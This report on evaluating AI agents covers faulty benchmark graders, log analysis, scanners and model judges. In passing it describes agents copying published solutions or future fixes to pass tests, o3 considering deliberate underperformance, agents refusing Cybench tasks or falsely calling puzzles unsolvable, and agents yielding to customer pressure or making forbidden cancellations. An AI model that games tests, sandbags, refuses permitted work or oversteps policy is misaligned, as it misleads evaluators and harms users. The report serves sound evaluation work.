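Supporters of code checks can reply that all of these are faults in software, which developers know how to find and fix. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to do this with CVE-Bench and removed an overestimate of 33 points. Their advice, together with Anthropic's and Liu's, gives a procedure that a small team could follow:

1. **Run a reference solution for every task.** This is a known correct piece of work, and the grader should pass it. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a useful variation, in which the tester solves each case exactly as the instructions say and records how close the result comes to the target. Its audit of one test set found 28 faults in the graders, 24 of them false fails.
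2. **Run trivial agents.** One should do nothing, one should refuse every request, and one should list every possible answer. If any of them passes a task, the tester should change the task or publish the trivial agent's score beside the others.
3. **Report the share of trials that the grader scored.** Trials that it missed belong in a separate column, not among the failures.
4. **Record the version of the grader and tasks with every score.** Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page does this. After a major change to its test setup in February 2026, Epoch AI gave the benchmark a new version number, tested key models again and left older results out of its main graph.
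5. **Publish the differences after any re-grade.** A table of the tasks whose results changed lets readers see whether the new grader corrected errors or introduced them. Someone should read a sample of those trials.

Anthropic adds that a task that no agent passes in 100 trials is more often broken than too hard. Repeated success can also be suspicious. In CVE-Bench, agents kept succeeding at one kind of attack because the setup contained a shortcut.

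These checks would have caught some of the faults easily and missed others:

| Fault | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A do-nothing agent passes 38% of airline tasks | A trivial agent |
| Websites change after OSWorld's release | Running the reference solutions again |
| METR's grader requires more than the instructions do | A reference solution that stops exactly at the stated score |
| HAL's grader scores only 51% of one scaffold's trials | The share of trials graded |
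| A re-grade lowers telephone scores by up to 82 points | A table of differences |
| The pylint tests require a function name that the agent can't know | A second correct solution, by someone who hasn't seen the first |
| The seaborn test doesn't try gaps in x alone | Extra tests, or a person who reads the patch |
| A patch works, but the project wouldn't accept it | A judgement of its quality |

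The doubled costs and the grader's log entries need separate checks. Liu recommends counting each model call once and labelling every recorded action with who or what took it.

Reference solutions are least useful for detecting SWE-bench's main problem, tests that reject correct solutions. The human fix for the pylint task passes because its author wrote the tests to go with it. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar problem with graders that run without internet access. Testers can confirm that the known fix passes and an empty patch fails, but the grader may still reject a correct solution that needs different supporting software.

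Someone who understands the task therefore has to decide whether its test is fair, though often only once per task. A team can also correct a score for the grader's error rates if people have labelled enough trials to estimate them.

Quality takes more work to judge, because every patch is different. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, had maintainers write down in advance what their projects would accept. The company says in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. *sudo L7* (2026), another coding benchmark, uses a model as the judge. It runs the project's tests where it can and gives the judge the results as evidence, but never counts them as the score.

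## Is the final result enough, or must the logs be read?

When Marius Buleandra of Anthropic tested a new model as a data analyst, it scored nine points higher than its predecessor. Buleandra planned to tell Anthropic's researchers about the gain, but read the logs first. According to Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, the new model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the test harness. After Buleandra fixed the harness, much of the gain disappeared.

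Neither score showed this. Buleandra found the cause by comparing the two models' logs side by side. Arize, which sells software for storing and reading logs, doesn't say how much gain remained, so some of that gain may have been real.

### What a log of one airline trial contains

Suppose the airline in Emma Kim's task runs its agent with a prompt-logging tool. Kim sends her reservation number, and the tool records three steps before she gets an answer:

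| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| **Model call** | The instructions, the policy, the list of tools and the conversation so far | A request to look up reservation EHGLP3 |
| **Tool call** | The reservation number | The booking, with its date, class and insurance |
| **Model call** | Everything from the first call, plus the booking | A message refusing to cancel |

The tool nests these steps under the message that started them. A step is called a run in LangSmith, an observation in Langfuse and a span in Braintrust. According to LangChain's *Observability concepts*, all the steps that follow one customer message in LangSmith form a trace, and the traces of a whole conversation form a thread. LangSmith can flatten the thread into a plain list of messages, which is easier to read but no longer shows how the steps were nested.

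According to PromptLayer's *Request Logs*, the tool can store each model call's input and output, the model's name, the start and end times, the number of tokens, the estimated cost, any error, and the prompt template. When a developer rewrites the agent's instructions, the stored template lets the team compare calls made with the old and new wording. Tools such as Langfuse estimate the cost from the token counts and a price list.

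Scores and comments are added later. A code check might give Kim's trial a 1 because her reservation still exists, and a reviewer might add that the agent never explained which rule prevented the cancellation. In Langfuse, a score can apply to a whole conversation, one trace or a single step. Braintrust has a review mode where people score logged conversations, partly to check the automatic scores.

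### Tools for product teams and tools for researchers

PromptLayer, LangSmith, Langfuse, Braintrust and Phoenix are mainly for teams that build and run a product. They record an agent while it works and help developers fix the problems they find. PromptLayer users can turn logged failures into test data. LangSmith and Langfuse keep live traffic separate from development work. Phoenix, an open-source tool from Arize, can replay a model call with different inputs, so a developer can see whether new instructions would have changed the reply.

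Inspect Scout and Docent are mainly for researchers, who usually want to know how often something happened across a large set of finished trials. Meridian Labs built Scout with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Scout runs scanners, programs that search each log for one thing, either by matching words or by using a language model. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* includes an example scanner that checks whether a badly configured environment prevented the agent from finishing.

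Docent, from the research lab Transluce, helps researchers turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a written procedure that a model judge can follow. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes how a user can combine exact database queries with steps in which a model reads the results. For example, a researcher could query for every failed airline trial, then have a model read only those.

The two groups overlap. LangChain has a feature that searches logs for recurring failures, and Scout can import logs from Phoenix and LangSmith, so a company can record its agent with a product tool and study the same logs with a research tool.

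### Why Kirgis and colleagues think scores are not enough

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for reading logs. They argue that a benchmark score alone can't support three conclusions people draw from it: that the agent has a certain ability, that the ability will be useful in real work, and that the agent is safe to use.

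A score can overstate ability when an agent finds a way around the task. Agents working on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, found published solutions online. On SWE-bench, some looked up a later version of the project that already contained the fix. A score can also understate ability. Researchers at Transluce improved an agent's results on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages.

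Logs can also help a tester predict how useful an agent will be. If most of its failures on web tasks come from pop-up windows, fixing that may make it much more useful. On a scientific programming benchmark, some agents wrote their own unit tests, which correlated with progress on parts of the tasks. The final scores didn't reflect that progress because hardly any agent completed a whole task.

A score of 0 doesn't show how much harm an agent did. HAL's logs include harmful failures, and Kirgis and colleagues add a coding example in which an agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of a project both score 0. A pass can also hide a problem. According to its written reasoning, OpenAI's o3 model considered deliberately doing badly on a test, then answered honestly.

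These are collected examples, so they show that each problem occurs but not how common it is. Ordinary software could also detect some of these problems. For instance, a code check can easily detect a deleted branch, but only if somebody thought of that danger before the test. Someone who reads the logs may notice a problem that nobody expected.

### How much did dropping faulty airline tasks prove?

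Kirgis and colleagues tested their argument on the original tau-bench airline tasks. They used logs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to check whether agents were failing because the tasks were faulty.

The researchers first looked for tasks on which fewer than 5% of trials succeeded, or on which stronger models did relatively worse than weaker ones. They used these tasks to write instructions for two model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judge received the log of a failed trial, along with the policy and the answer key. It was told to flag the task only if the agent had followed the policy and reasonably done what the customer asked, and a fault in the task best explained the failure. The researchers then checked the tasks by hand.

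Researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had unclear instructions for the simulated customer, such as a request to cancel a reservation without saying which one. The other eight had errors in the database or the grading. When the researchers dropped these tasks, the models' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

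Most of the rise in average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0% comes from dropping 25 low-scoring tasks, so it does not by itself show a large hidden ability. An average of 20.8% on 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 tasks solved every time, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is equivalent to 10. The dropped tasks therefore contributed only about 0.4 of a task, an average pass^5 of 1.6%. Dropping 25 tasks that no agent ever solved reliably would have raised the average to 41.6%, whether those tasks were faulty or just very hard.

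The evidence that the tasks were faulty therefore comes from checking each one by hand, not from the increase, and it is fairly good. Researchers at Amazon had separately flagged 24 of the 50 tasks, and 20 of those were also on the list from Kirgis and colleagues. If the two groups had picked tasks at random, their lists would have shared about 12.

Every task on the final list had been flagged by at least one of the model judges, which looked only at failed trials. The screening could therefore find tasks where good work was marked as a failure, but not tasks where bad work was marked as a pass. The remaining 25 tasks could still include some that an agent passes by doing nothing, so 40.0% may be too high as a measure of skill.

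Other audits show the difference between searching for errors and estimating how common they are. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, looked for errors in questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. This finds errors efficiently but, as the paper acknowledges, leaves the overall error rate unknown. *SALUS* (2026) instead took a random sample of 200 from 1,534 tasks about writing database queries. A manual review found errors in 68 of the 200, or 34%, which is a fair estimate for the whole set.

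Dropping a task also removes whatever skill it tested. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected benchmark of data-processing tasks, kept its ambiguous descriptions because agents should be able to handle ambiguity. That reason is reasonable if the agent can look up the missing information or ask for it. It is weaker for the airline tasks, because a simulated customer whose script doesn't say which reservation to cancel can't give a reliable answer.

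The best test would be to repair the 25 tasks and run the agents again. The average would stay at about 20% if they failed all the repaired tasks, and rise to 40% if they did as well on them as on the other 25. When Liu re-graded old airline trials under tau2-bench's revised criteria for 14 tasks, no model's score changed by more than 7 points. That comparison covers fewer tasks, uses average success rates, and didn't give agents a new attempt, but it suggests that repairing tasks can affect scores much less than dropping them.

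### Two models that fail for different reasons

The second part of the airline study tested how agents respond when customers press for something the policy forbids. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to do this. A model judge looked for trials in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline choosing between them by score alone would miss this difference. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only 13 tasks and a model judge did the counting. Both models are also now old.

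The database check would normally fail an agent that gives in to pressure, so the two models presumably had similar scores because Gemini 2.5 Flash failed more often for other reasons. Im's four-box code check could show part of this without anyone reading a log, since cancelling Kim's booking counts as a premature commitment. But the check puts an agent that misreads the booking date in the same box as one that gives in to pressure. An airline would correct these faults differently, so it needs the log to tell them apart.

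Kirgis and colleagues predict that some models would do catastrophically worse with customers who push. How much worse depends on how many customers push, which the airline would have to find out from its own conversations.

### Seven steps from a question to a count

Reading a few logs can suggest what went wrong, but a tester needs a method to measure how often it happened. AISI and researchers from several other organisations proposed one in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). They illustrate it with a test in which agents sometimes refused to do the task.

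1. **Define the purpose.** The researchers had run agents on the 40 Cybench puzzles, ten times each, and wanted to know whether they could trust the results.
2. **Build a database of logs.** They collected logs from this and similar tests, removed empty and unfinished trials, and gave all the records the same format.
3. **Read some logs.** The scores were unexpectedly low. In several low-scoring trials, the agent had called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found some of these trials but missed agents that refused in other words.
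4. **Sharpen the question.** "Can we trust the results?" became "Are agents failing because they refuse?" The researchers listed signs of refusal, including direct statements and switching to unrelated activity.
5. **Build a scanner.** They had a language model read each log and choose one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or critical refusal. A partial refusal meant that the agent objected but still made real progress. The scanner had to read the whole log, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early runs, the scanning model sometimes started working on the puzzle instead of grading the log, so the researchers made its instructions clearer.
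6. **Check it against human labels.** One of the researchers labelled a sample of trials by hand, and the scanner chose the same label 99.0% of the time. Reviewing the results also showed that some agents gave up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable. The researchers added this to the definition of indirect refusal and ran the scanner again.
7. **Use the results.** They counted refusals for each model. They could also run those trials again, or test whether refusing predicted failure.

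The example explains the method well, but the 99.0% is weaker evidence than it looks. One person supplied the labels, and the researchers used the same labelled trials to improve the scanner and to recheck it. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking the final version on trials that weren't used to develop it. The paper also names GPT-5 as the scanning model but attributes the result to Claude Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which model the figure describes.

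Dubois and colleagues suggest reading a sample of logs that includes both passes and failures, and logs of different lengths. They also recommend looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may mean the agent found a shortcut, and at agents that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

How accurate the scanner has to be depends on what the tester wants to claim. One confirmed case is enough to warn an airline that its agent sometimes charges the wrong card, so the scanner should flag anything doubtful for a person to check. To report how often this happens, the tester also has to know how many cases the scanner misses. Kirgis and colleagues advise counting passed and failed trials separately. A forbidden shortcut doesn't raise an agent's score if the agent takes it only in trials that it fails anyway.

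### Objections to reading logs

Judging an agent only by its results is fair when someone can check all the finished work, including any side effects. A customer who wanted a flight cancelled doesn't care which tools the agent used. But people also use test scores to predict how an agent will do on work it hasn't seen yet. An agent that copied a puzzle's solution from a website may fail the next puzzle if nobody has published the answer. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want testers to ask whether the agent would still succeed if the conditions changed slightly.

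Kirgis and colleagues accept that, in theory, a well-made benchmark wouldn't need its logs read, but they doubt that anyone can foresee every shortcut an agent might take, especially as tasks get longer. Making better benchmarks also depends on reading logs. Tau-bench's builders read them to find ambiguities in their tasks, and the airline study found more ambiguities in the finished version.

A harder objection to answer is that language models do most of the reading and make mistakes of their own. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out a long task. But they confirmed faults in only 23 of the 35 tasks that GPT-5 flagged and 24 of the 33 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged, so roughly three in ten flags were false alarms. The models helped narrow the search, but relying on their verdicts without checking them would have removed at least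 eight more tasks from the benchmark.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, uses several models to reduce this problem. It had too many logs for people to read every one. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three models review each log, using a list of known ways to cheat and a description of the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5. Averaging reduces the effect of an odd mistake by one model, but it helps less when all three make the same mistake.

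Reading logs also costs money that a tester could spend on more tasks or trials. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading logs is usually the better use of that money, because a judge reads a finished log only a few times, while a new trial needs a model call at every step. They don't give a cost comparison, and the answer probably depends on whether the tester wants to narrow the margin of error, which takes more tasks, or understand the score, which logs can help with. Some analysis needs no model calls, and *Transect* (2026), a tool for studying long trials, includes scanners that extract information without them. A small team can start by reading logs by hand. At five minutes each, 40 failed trials take a little over three hours.

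Privacy is a more serious obstacle for companies with real customers, since a log may contain names, addresses and payment details. Braintrust lets a company mask such details before they leave its own software. Redpanda's *See What Your Agent Did* describes a setting that keeps the outline of each conversation but not its content. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing personal details and giving only approved outside evaluators access to the logs. These measures can also remove evidence. If the tool masks customers' names and user numbers, a reader may not see that the agent opened the wrong person's booking.

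### What a log cannot show

A log contains only what the software recorded and kept. LangChain limits a LangSmith trace to 25,000 steps and rejects any more. It deletes traces after 180 days unless the user has copied them to a dataset. Langfuse sends records in the background, so a short program can lose records by finishing before they are sent. A reader may not be able to tell a missing step from one the agent never took. Logs can also include things the agent didn't do, as when HAL's harness mixed the grader's actions with the agent's.

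Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and concluded that even detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. Among other things, they checked whether logging methods record an agent's permissions. Without that information, a reader can see that an agent issued a refund but not whether it was allowed to.

Reading the log also can't replace checking the outcome. In one of the faulty airline tasks, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price. A log may show that the agent called the right tool with the right details, but the tester has to check the database to see whether the passenger has the better seat.

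A model's written reasoning needs similar care because it is also model output and may leave out whatever determined the answer. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) followed the seven-step method to build a scanner for cases where a model's reasoning doesn't match its final answer. The scanner can expose a contradiction, but reasoning that matches the answer may still be a poor explanation of it.

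A log also doesn't show what the agent would have done in other circumstances. If the agent cancels Kim's booking just after she mentions the insurance, the log alone doesn't establish that her remark was the cause. The agent may have misread the booking date and been about to cancel anyway. To find out, the tester has to run the task many times both with and without the remark and compare how often the agent cancels.

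## Can a model judge stand in for a human scorer?

Human scoring can be very slow. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every step agents took on 305 desktop computer tasks, and an annotator spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. Their best model judge labelled the same steps for about 80 cents a task.

A judge that cheap is very useful if its verdicts match a careful person's. In several 2026 studies, judges' verdicts on whether an agent had succeeded matched people's in 58% to 97% of trials. The highest agreement came from a judge that had something close to an answer key, which a company doesn't have for live conversations.

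### How to build a judge

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical model judge, which scores agents that operate a simulated iPhone. The judge receives the goal, the agent's actions with a screenshot for each step, the final screen and the agent's answer. It also receives a numbered list of criteria, and may mark a criterion as satisfied only if the log contains clear evidence for it.

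The tester has to decide what the judge sees. In Emma Kim's trial, the judge could see either the conversation alone or the conversation plus the tool results, the airline's policy and the final state of the database. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an Apple benchmark for agents that work with images, tells its judge to trust tool results and the database but not the agent's own claims.

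The criteria, or rubric, tell the judge what to look for. Anthropic gives examples for a customer-service agent, including "Resolution was clearly explained" and a requirement that the answer rest on the policy the agent looked up. The second is easier to judge, because the log contains the policy. Vague criteria produce inconsistent verdicts. A rubric for Kim's trial might be:

- the agent looked up her reservation before answering;
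- it refused to cancel;
- it refused again after she mentioned the insurance;
- the reason it gave matches the policy.

Arize's *evaluator best practices* recommends splitting a broad question such as "is this response good?" into smaller ones. Each is easier to judge, and the separate results show what went wrong. In *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the judge considers each criterion independently, and a trial succeeds only if it meets them all.

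The judge should also be allowed to answer "unknown", according to BestHub's *Decoding Anthropic’s Agent Evaluation Methodology*, a summary of Anthropic's guide. Without that option, it has to guess when the log doesn't contain the answer. A person can score the cases marked "unknown". The tester should report how many there were, because a judge that answers only the easy cases will look more accurate than it is.

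Finally, the judge must give its verdict in a fixed format so the harness can read it. Jang and colleagues ask the judge to mark each criterion true or false, with a reason, and to give an overall verdict. The tester also needs a rule for unclear results. Im called the judge twice per trial, counting a split verdict as a pass and an unreadable reply as a failure.

Small design choices can greatly affect how often a model judge is wrong. Jang and colleagues also tried a judge that looked at each step separately and accepted a criterion if any one step seemed to satisfy it. It wrongly accepted 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the judge that read the whole trial.

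### Position, length and family

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears, such as first in a pair. It is small in some recent models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a test of 21 judges, reports an average of 0.020 for three Anthropic models and 0.004 for Kimi K2.5, where zero means no bias. But *BabelJudge* (2026) reports that when testers swapped the order of two answers in Swahili, the judge's verdict stayed the same only 48% of the time. The judge had no strong overall preference for either position, so an average would have hidden this inconsistency. Testers can detect it by running every comparison in both orders.

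Model judges with a length bias usually favour longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* measured a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges, but it used a single chat benchmark and one rubric, and it warns against generalising. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. *BabelJudge* measured a larger length effect in Hindi (0.250) than in English (0.075).

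A judge may also favour answers from its own model or family. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found this among judges that read images as well as text, but in *Judging the Judges* the judges didn't consistently prefer their own family. Jang and colleagues checked whether their judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, was generous to agents built on OpenAI's models. A Gemini judge passed those agents' trials more often than GPT-5.4 Mini did, by 3 percentage points on average, the opposite of what favouritism would produce. The Gemini judge wasn't more lenient with every agent, since it passed fewer of a Claude agent's trials. Ma and colleagues also found no sign that their Claude judge favoured Claude agents.

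Most research on these biases tests judges that choose between two answers. Answer order can't affect a judge that scores one trial at a time. The greater risk with such a judge is that it passes or fails too many trials overall.

### Why 90% agreement can be poor

Suppose a person and a judge score the same 100 trials:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Person passes** | 85 | 5 |
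| **Person fails** | 5 | 5 |

The model judge and the human scorer agreed on 90 of the 100 trials, but the judge caught only five of the ten bad ones. A judge that passed every trial would also have agreed with the human 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two scorers would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each scorer gave verdicts at random while keeping the same pass rate. Both scorers pass 90% of trials, so by chance they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. So pₑ is 0.82 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, researchers often call anything above 0.6 substantial.

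If half of the 100 trials had been bad and the scorers had still agreed on 90, with the ten disagreements evenly split, kappa would have been 0.80 and the judge would have caught 45 of the 50 bad trials.

MM-ToolSandBox uses a second judge to check whether the simulated user behaved plausibly. This judge agreed with a human annotator on 77 of 100 trials. The annotator found implausible behavior in only ten trials, so passing every trial would have given 90% agreement. The judge caught four of those ten and wrongly failed 17 of the others, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.14.

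Kappa has weaknesses of its own. Jang and colleagues point out that it falls when one verdict is much more common than the other, so values from samples with different pass rates aren't directly comparable. It also doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. Ma and colleagues compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 100 trials, of which the people passed 44:

| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Bad trials passed | Good trials failed |
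|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3.5-397B** | 87% | 0.74 | 18% | 7% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 86% | 0.71 | 4% | 27% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 84% | 0.68 | 16% | 16% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 80% | 0.58 | 4% | 41% |

Claude and Qwen have almost the same kappa but tend to make opposite errors. Ma and colleagues chose Claude, which rarely passes bad work, and accept that their benchmark underestimates success rates as a result. An airline worried about wrong refunds would probably make the same choice. A team that reads every failed trial might prefer Qwen, because fewer of those trials would be wrongly marked as failures.

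### Im's study of forbidden changes

Im's November 2026 study gives the strongest reason for caution. Im tested two agents, built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 airline and 40 shop tasks from tau2-bench. Each agent attempted each task three times without extra safeguards and three times with each of three sets of safeguards, for 2,160 trials.

A judge based on GPT-4.1 mini scored every trial twice. It was given the customer's situation, the conversation and the tool calls, but not the company's policy or the correct outcome. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of trials, and a developer could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy. But its verdicts matched the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2% of trials.

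Nearly all the disagreements were trials that the judge passed and the benchmark failed. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 trials that the benchmark failed, and it failed only 17 that the benchmark passed. A judge that passed every trial would have agreed with the benchmark 53.4% of the time, so this one did hardly any better. Its kappa works out at about 0.07.

The benchmark can be wrong too. Anthropic describes how Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a flight-booking policy and got the customer a better result, but the benchmark counted the attempt as a failure. Im therefore compared the benchmark and the judge with human labels on the 120 trials that people had scored. The benchmark agreed with people about 82% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, and the judge agreed about 58% of the time. Both figures are weighted to represent all 2,160 trials.

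In 11 of the labelled trials, the agent made a database change that the policy forbade, and the judge passed all 11. In Im's main example, the agent cancels a reservation it should have left alone, and the conversation ends politely.

Without the policy, a judge may be unable to identify a forbidden cancellation. Im added the policy, and the judge still passed all 11. The shortened logs were another possible cause. The software had truncated long tool results and removed the middle of long conversations, which affected at least 57 of the 120 labelled trials. With complete logs, the judge passed 10 of the 11 without the policy and all 11 with it.

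Im then gave the complete logs to two stronger models:

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct trials failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| **GPT-4.1 mini, with policy** | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| **GPT-4.1, with policy** | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy** | 0 | 51 | 40 |
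| **Im's simple rule** | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| **The benchmark's scoring** | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The "wrong decisions" are all the trials in which people thought the agent had made a wrong change or failed to make a necessary one. They include the 11 forbidden changes.

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was much better than the other judges but still passed six of the 11. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 trials that people considered fully correct. The policy made it stricter without making it better at telling good trials from bad. One possible reason is that the judge penalized missteps that the agent corrected before the end, which the human scorers had agreed to forgive, but the study doesn't test this.

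The simple rule, Im's four-box check, compares only whether the agent changed the database with whether the task called for a change. It caught all 11 forbidden changes and marked two of the 55 correct trials as failures.

The rule was bound to catch all 11 trials, because Im counted a trial among them only if the agent had made a change the task didn't call for, which is what the rule checks. The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test. The rule caught 24 of them, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol did without the policy. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task did call for a change, but the agent got the details or the timing wrong. The rule agreed with people on whether the agent had handled the request correctly 77% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference that could easily be chance.

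The rule also uses information from the benchmark that the judges didn't have, namely whether each task calls for a change. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request. That wouldn't be enough for cancellations, since the airline's policy allows some and forbids others. The company would have to write code that checks the booking against the four grounds, and one of those depends on the customer's reason for cancelling.

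Eleven cases is also a very small sample. If the cases were independent, the small judge's 11 out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate from 72% to 100%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's six out of 11 with a rate from 23% to 83%. All the judges were OpenAI models with the same basic instructions, and the agents they judged were also built on OpenAI models. The two human scorers were Im and a colleague.

The exact figures may therefore not apply elsewhere, but a separate study by Advani, which Im cites, supports the finding that judges can miss failures on this benchmark. The study covered 9,876 trials. Given one failed trial and one successful trial, its judges would have ranked them correctly at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

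### AgentRewardBench

Earlier judges of web agents were also too lenient. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 trials from five benchmarks, then tested 12 judges against those labels. Their main measure was precision, the share of a judge's passes that the experts agreed with. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of its passes were false.

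The benchmarks' own code checks made the opposite mistake of rejecting successful trials. Their precision was higher, at 83.8%, but they passed only 55.9% of the trials that experts considered successful, compared with 83.1% for the GPT-4o judge. If the task is to find a phone for sale, for example, a code check may accept only one particular listing and fail an agent that finds another suitable one. Code checks did better in Im's study, probably because the builders of tau-bench worked hard to give each task a single correct ending.

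Judges were far worse at identifying side effects, such as an agent buying several products nobody asked for. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. Giving the judge more evidence didn't always help. When it called a run successful, the experts agreed 64.5% of the time if it had a screenshot of the final page, and 62.1% if it also had a text description of the page.

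These judges used models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to phone agents, with newer models as judges. Its annotators also record whether each task was achievable, which helps separate a judge's mistakes from faults in the task.

### Better results in 2026

Three newer benchmarks report much closer agreement with people about whether a trial succeeded:

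| Benchmark | Judge | Labelled trials | Agreement | Kappa | What the judge had besides the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **iPrefBench** | Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 97% | 0.94 | Criteria, the user's hidden profile and the intended choices |
| **iOSWorld** | GPT-5.4 Mini | 128 | 89% | 0.77 | Criteria written for each task |
| **MM-ToolSandBox** | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 86% | 0.71 | Criteria and a list of changes to the database |

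OSWorld-Pro's judge has a harder task. For each step of a trial, it must identify which subgoal the agent was working on and determine whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. Wang and colleagues scored the answers with macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to "yes" and "no", so a judge can't score well by ignoring the rarer answer.

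The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly matched human scorers at recognising which subgoal the agent was working on (97 against 98) and whether it had completed it (94 against 98). It was much worse than they were at recognising progress (75 against 94) and judging whether a subgoal was possible (62 against 92). More reasoning made it better at recognising completed subgoals but worse at spotting impossible ones. At the highest reasoning setting, it called a subgoal impossible 5.1% of the time, compared with 15.3% for people.

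### Why the results differ so much

The evidence each judge had probably explains much of the difference. In one iPrefBench task, a user asks the agent to book "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow. The agent has to work out which restaurant that is and ask about the time and the number of people. The judge is given all the answers and only has to compare them with the booking. A judge reading a live conversation is more like Im's judge, which had to work out what the agent should have done.

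Agreement is also higher when the criteria are objective. In iOSWorld, the judge and the human scorers always agreed about whether the agent had tapped or selected the right thing, though there were only 27 such criteria. They disagreed on about 15% of the criteria about what the agent had reported to the user. OSWorld-Pro shows the same pattern, and people there also agreed with each other less about progress and feasibility than about completion.

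A model judge's flags are less reliable when failures are rare. In the three favourable studies, agents failed at least half of the tasks in most set-ups, so the judges had plenty of failures to find. Suppose a company's agent handles 1,000 live conversations and gets 20 wrong. A judge that catches 80% of the failures and wrongly fails 5% of the good conversations will flag 65, of which only 16 are real. It can still be useful, because a person can read 65 conversations much faster than 1,000. But counting its flags would make the agent's failure rate look like 6.5% when it is 2%.

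Who supplied the labels also matters. Each iPrefBench trial had one human scorer, so the 97% can't be compared with how often two people would have agreed. In iOSWorld, four people each scored different trials, and the judge's kappa ranged from 0.64 with one person to 0.92 with another.

The two studies also gave their human scorers different information. Ma and colleagues gave three people the same instructions and evidence as the judge, without showing them its verdicts. This tests whether the judge applies the instructions as a person would, but faulty instructions or evidence could mislead both the people and the judge. Im's scorers had the policy but the basic judge didn't, so that comparison tests whether the judge reached the right answer without it.

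A judge's results on one kind of work don't transfer reliably to another. On JudgeBench, a test of judges on difficult answers, *Reliability without Validity* reports a kappa of 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6 and an average of 0.467 for three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4. On iOSWorld, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.68 and did worse than the small GPT-5.4 Mini. The full GPT-5.4 came last of six judges, at 0.51, because it wrongly failed 27 of the 128 trials.

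Even a new agent on the same tasks can change the agreement rate. The 89% agreement in iOSWorld comes from trials by a Claude agent. Agreement was 81% for an agent built on GPT-5.4 Mini and 75% for one built on Gemini 3 Flash, though each figure comes from only 32 trials.

### When a judge can replace a person

A judge can take over routine scoring from people if:

- it sees everything a person would need to decide, including the final state of the environment;
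- the criteria are specific enough that two experts would normally reach the same verdict;
- its verdicts match people's on trials that nobody used to write its instructions, including plenty of the failures that matter most;
- people check it again whenever the agent, the judge's model or its instructions change.

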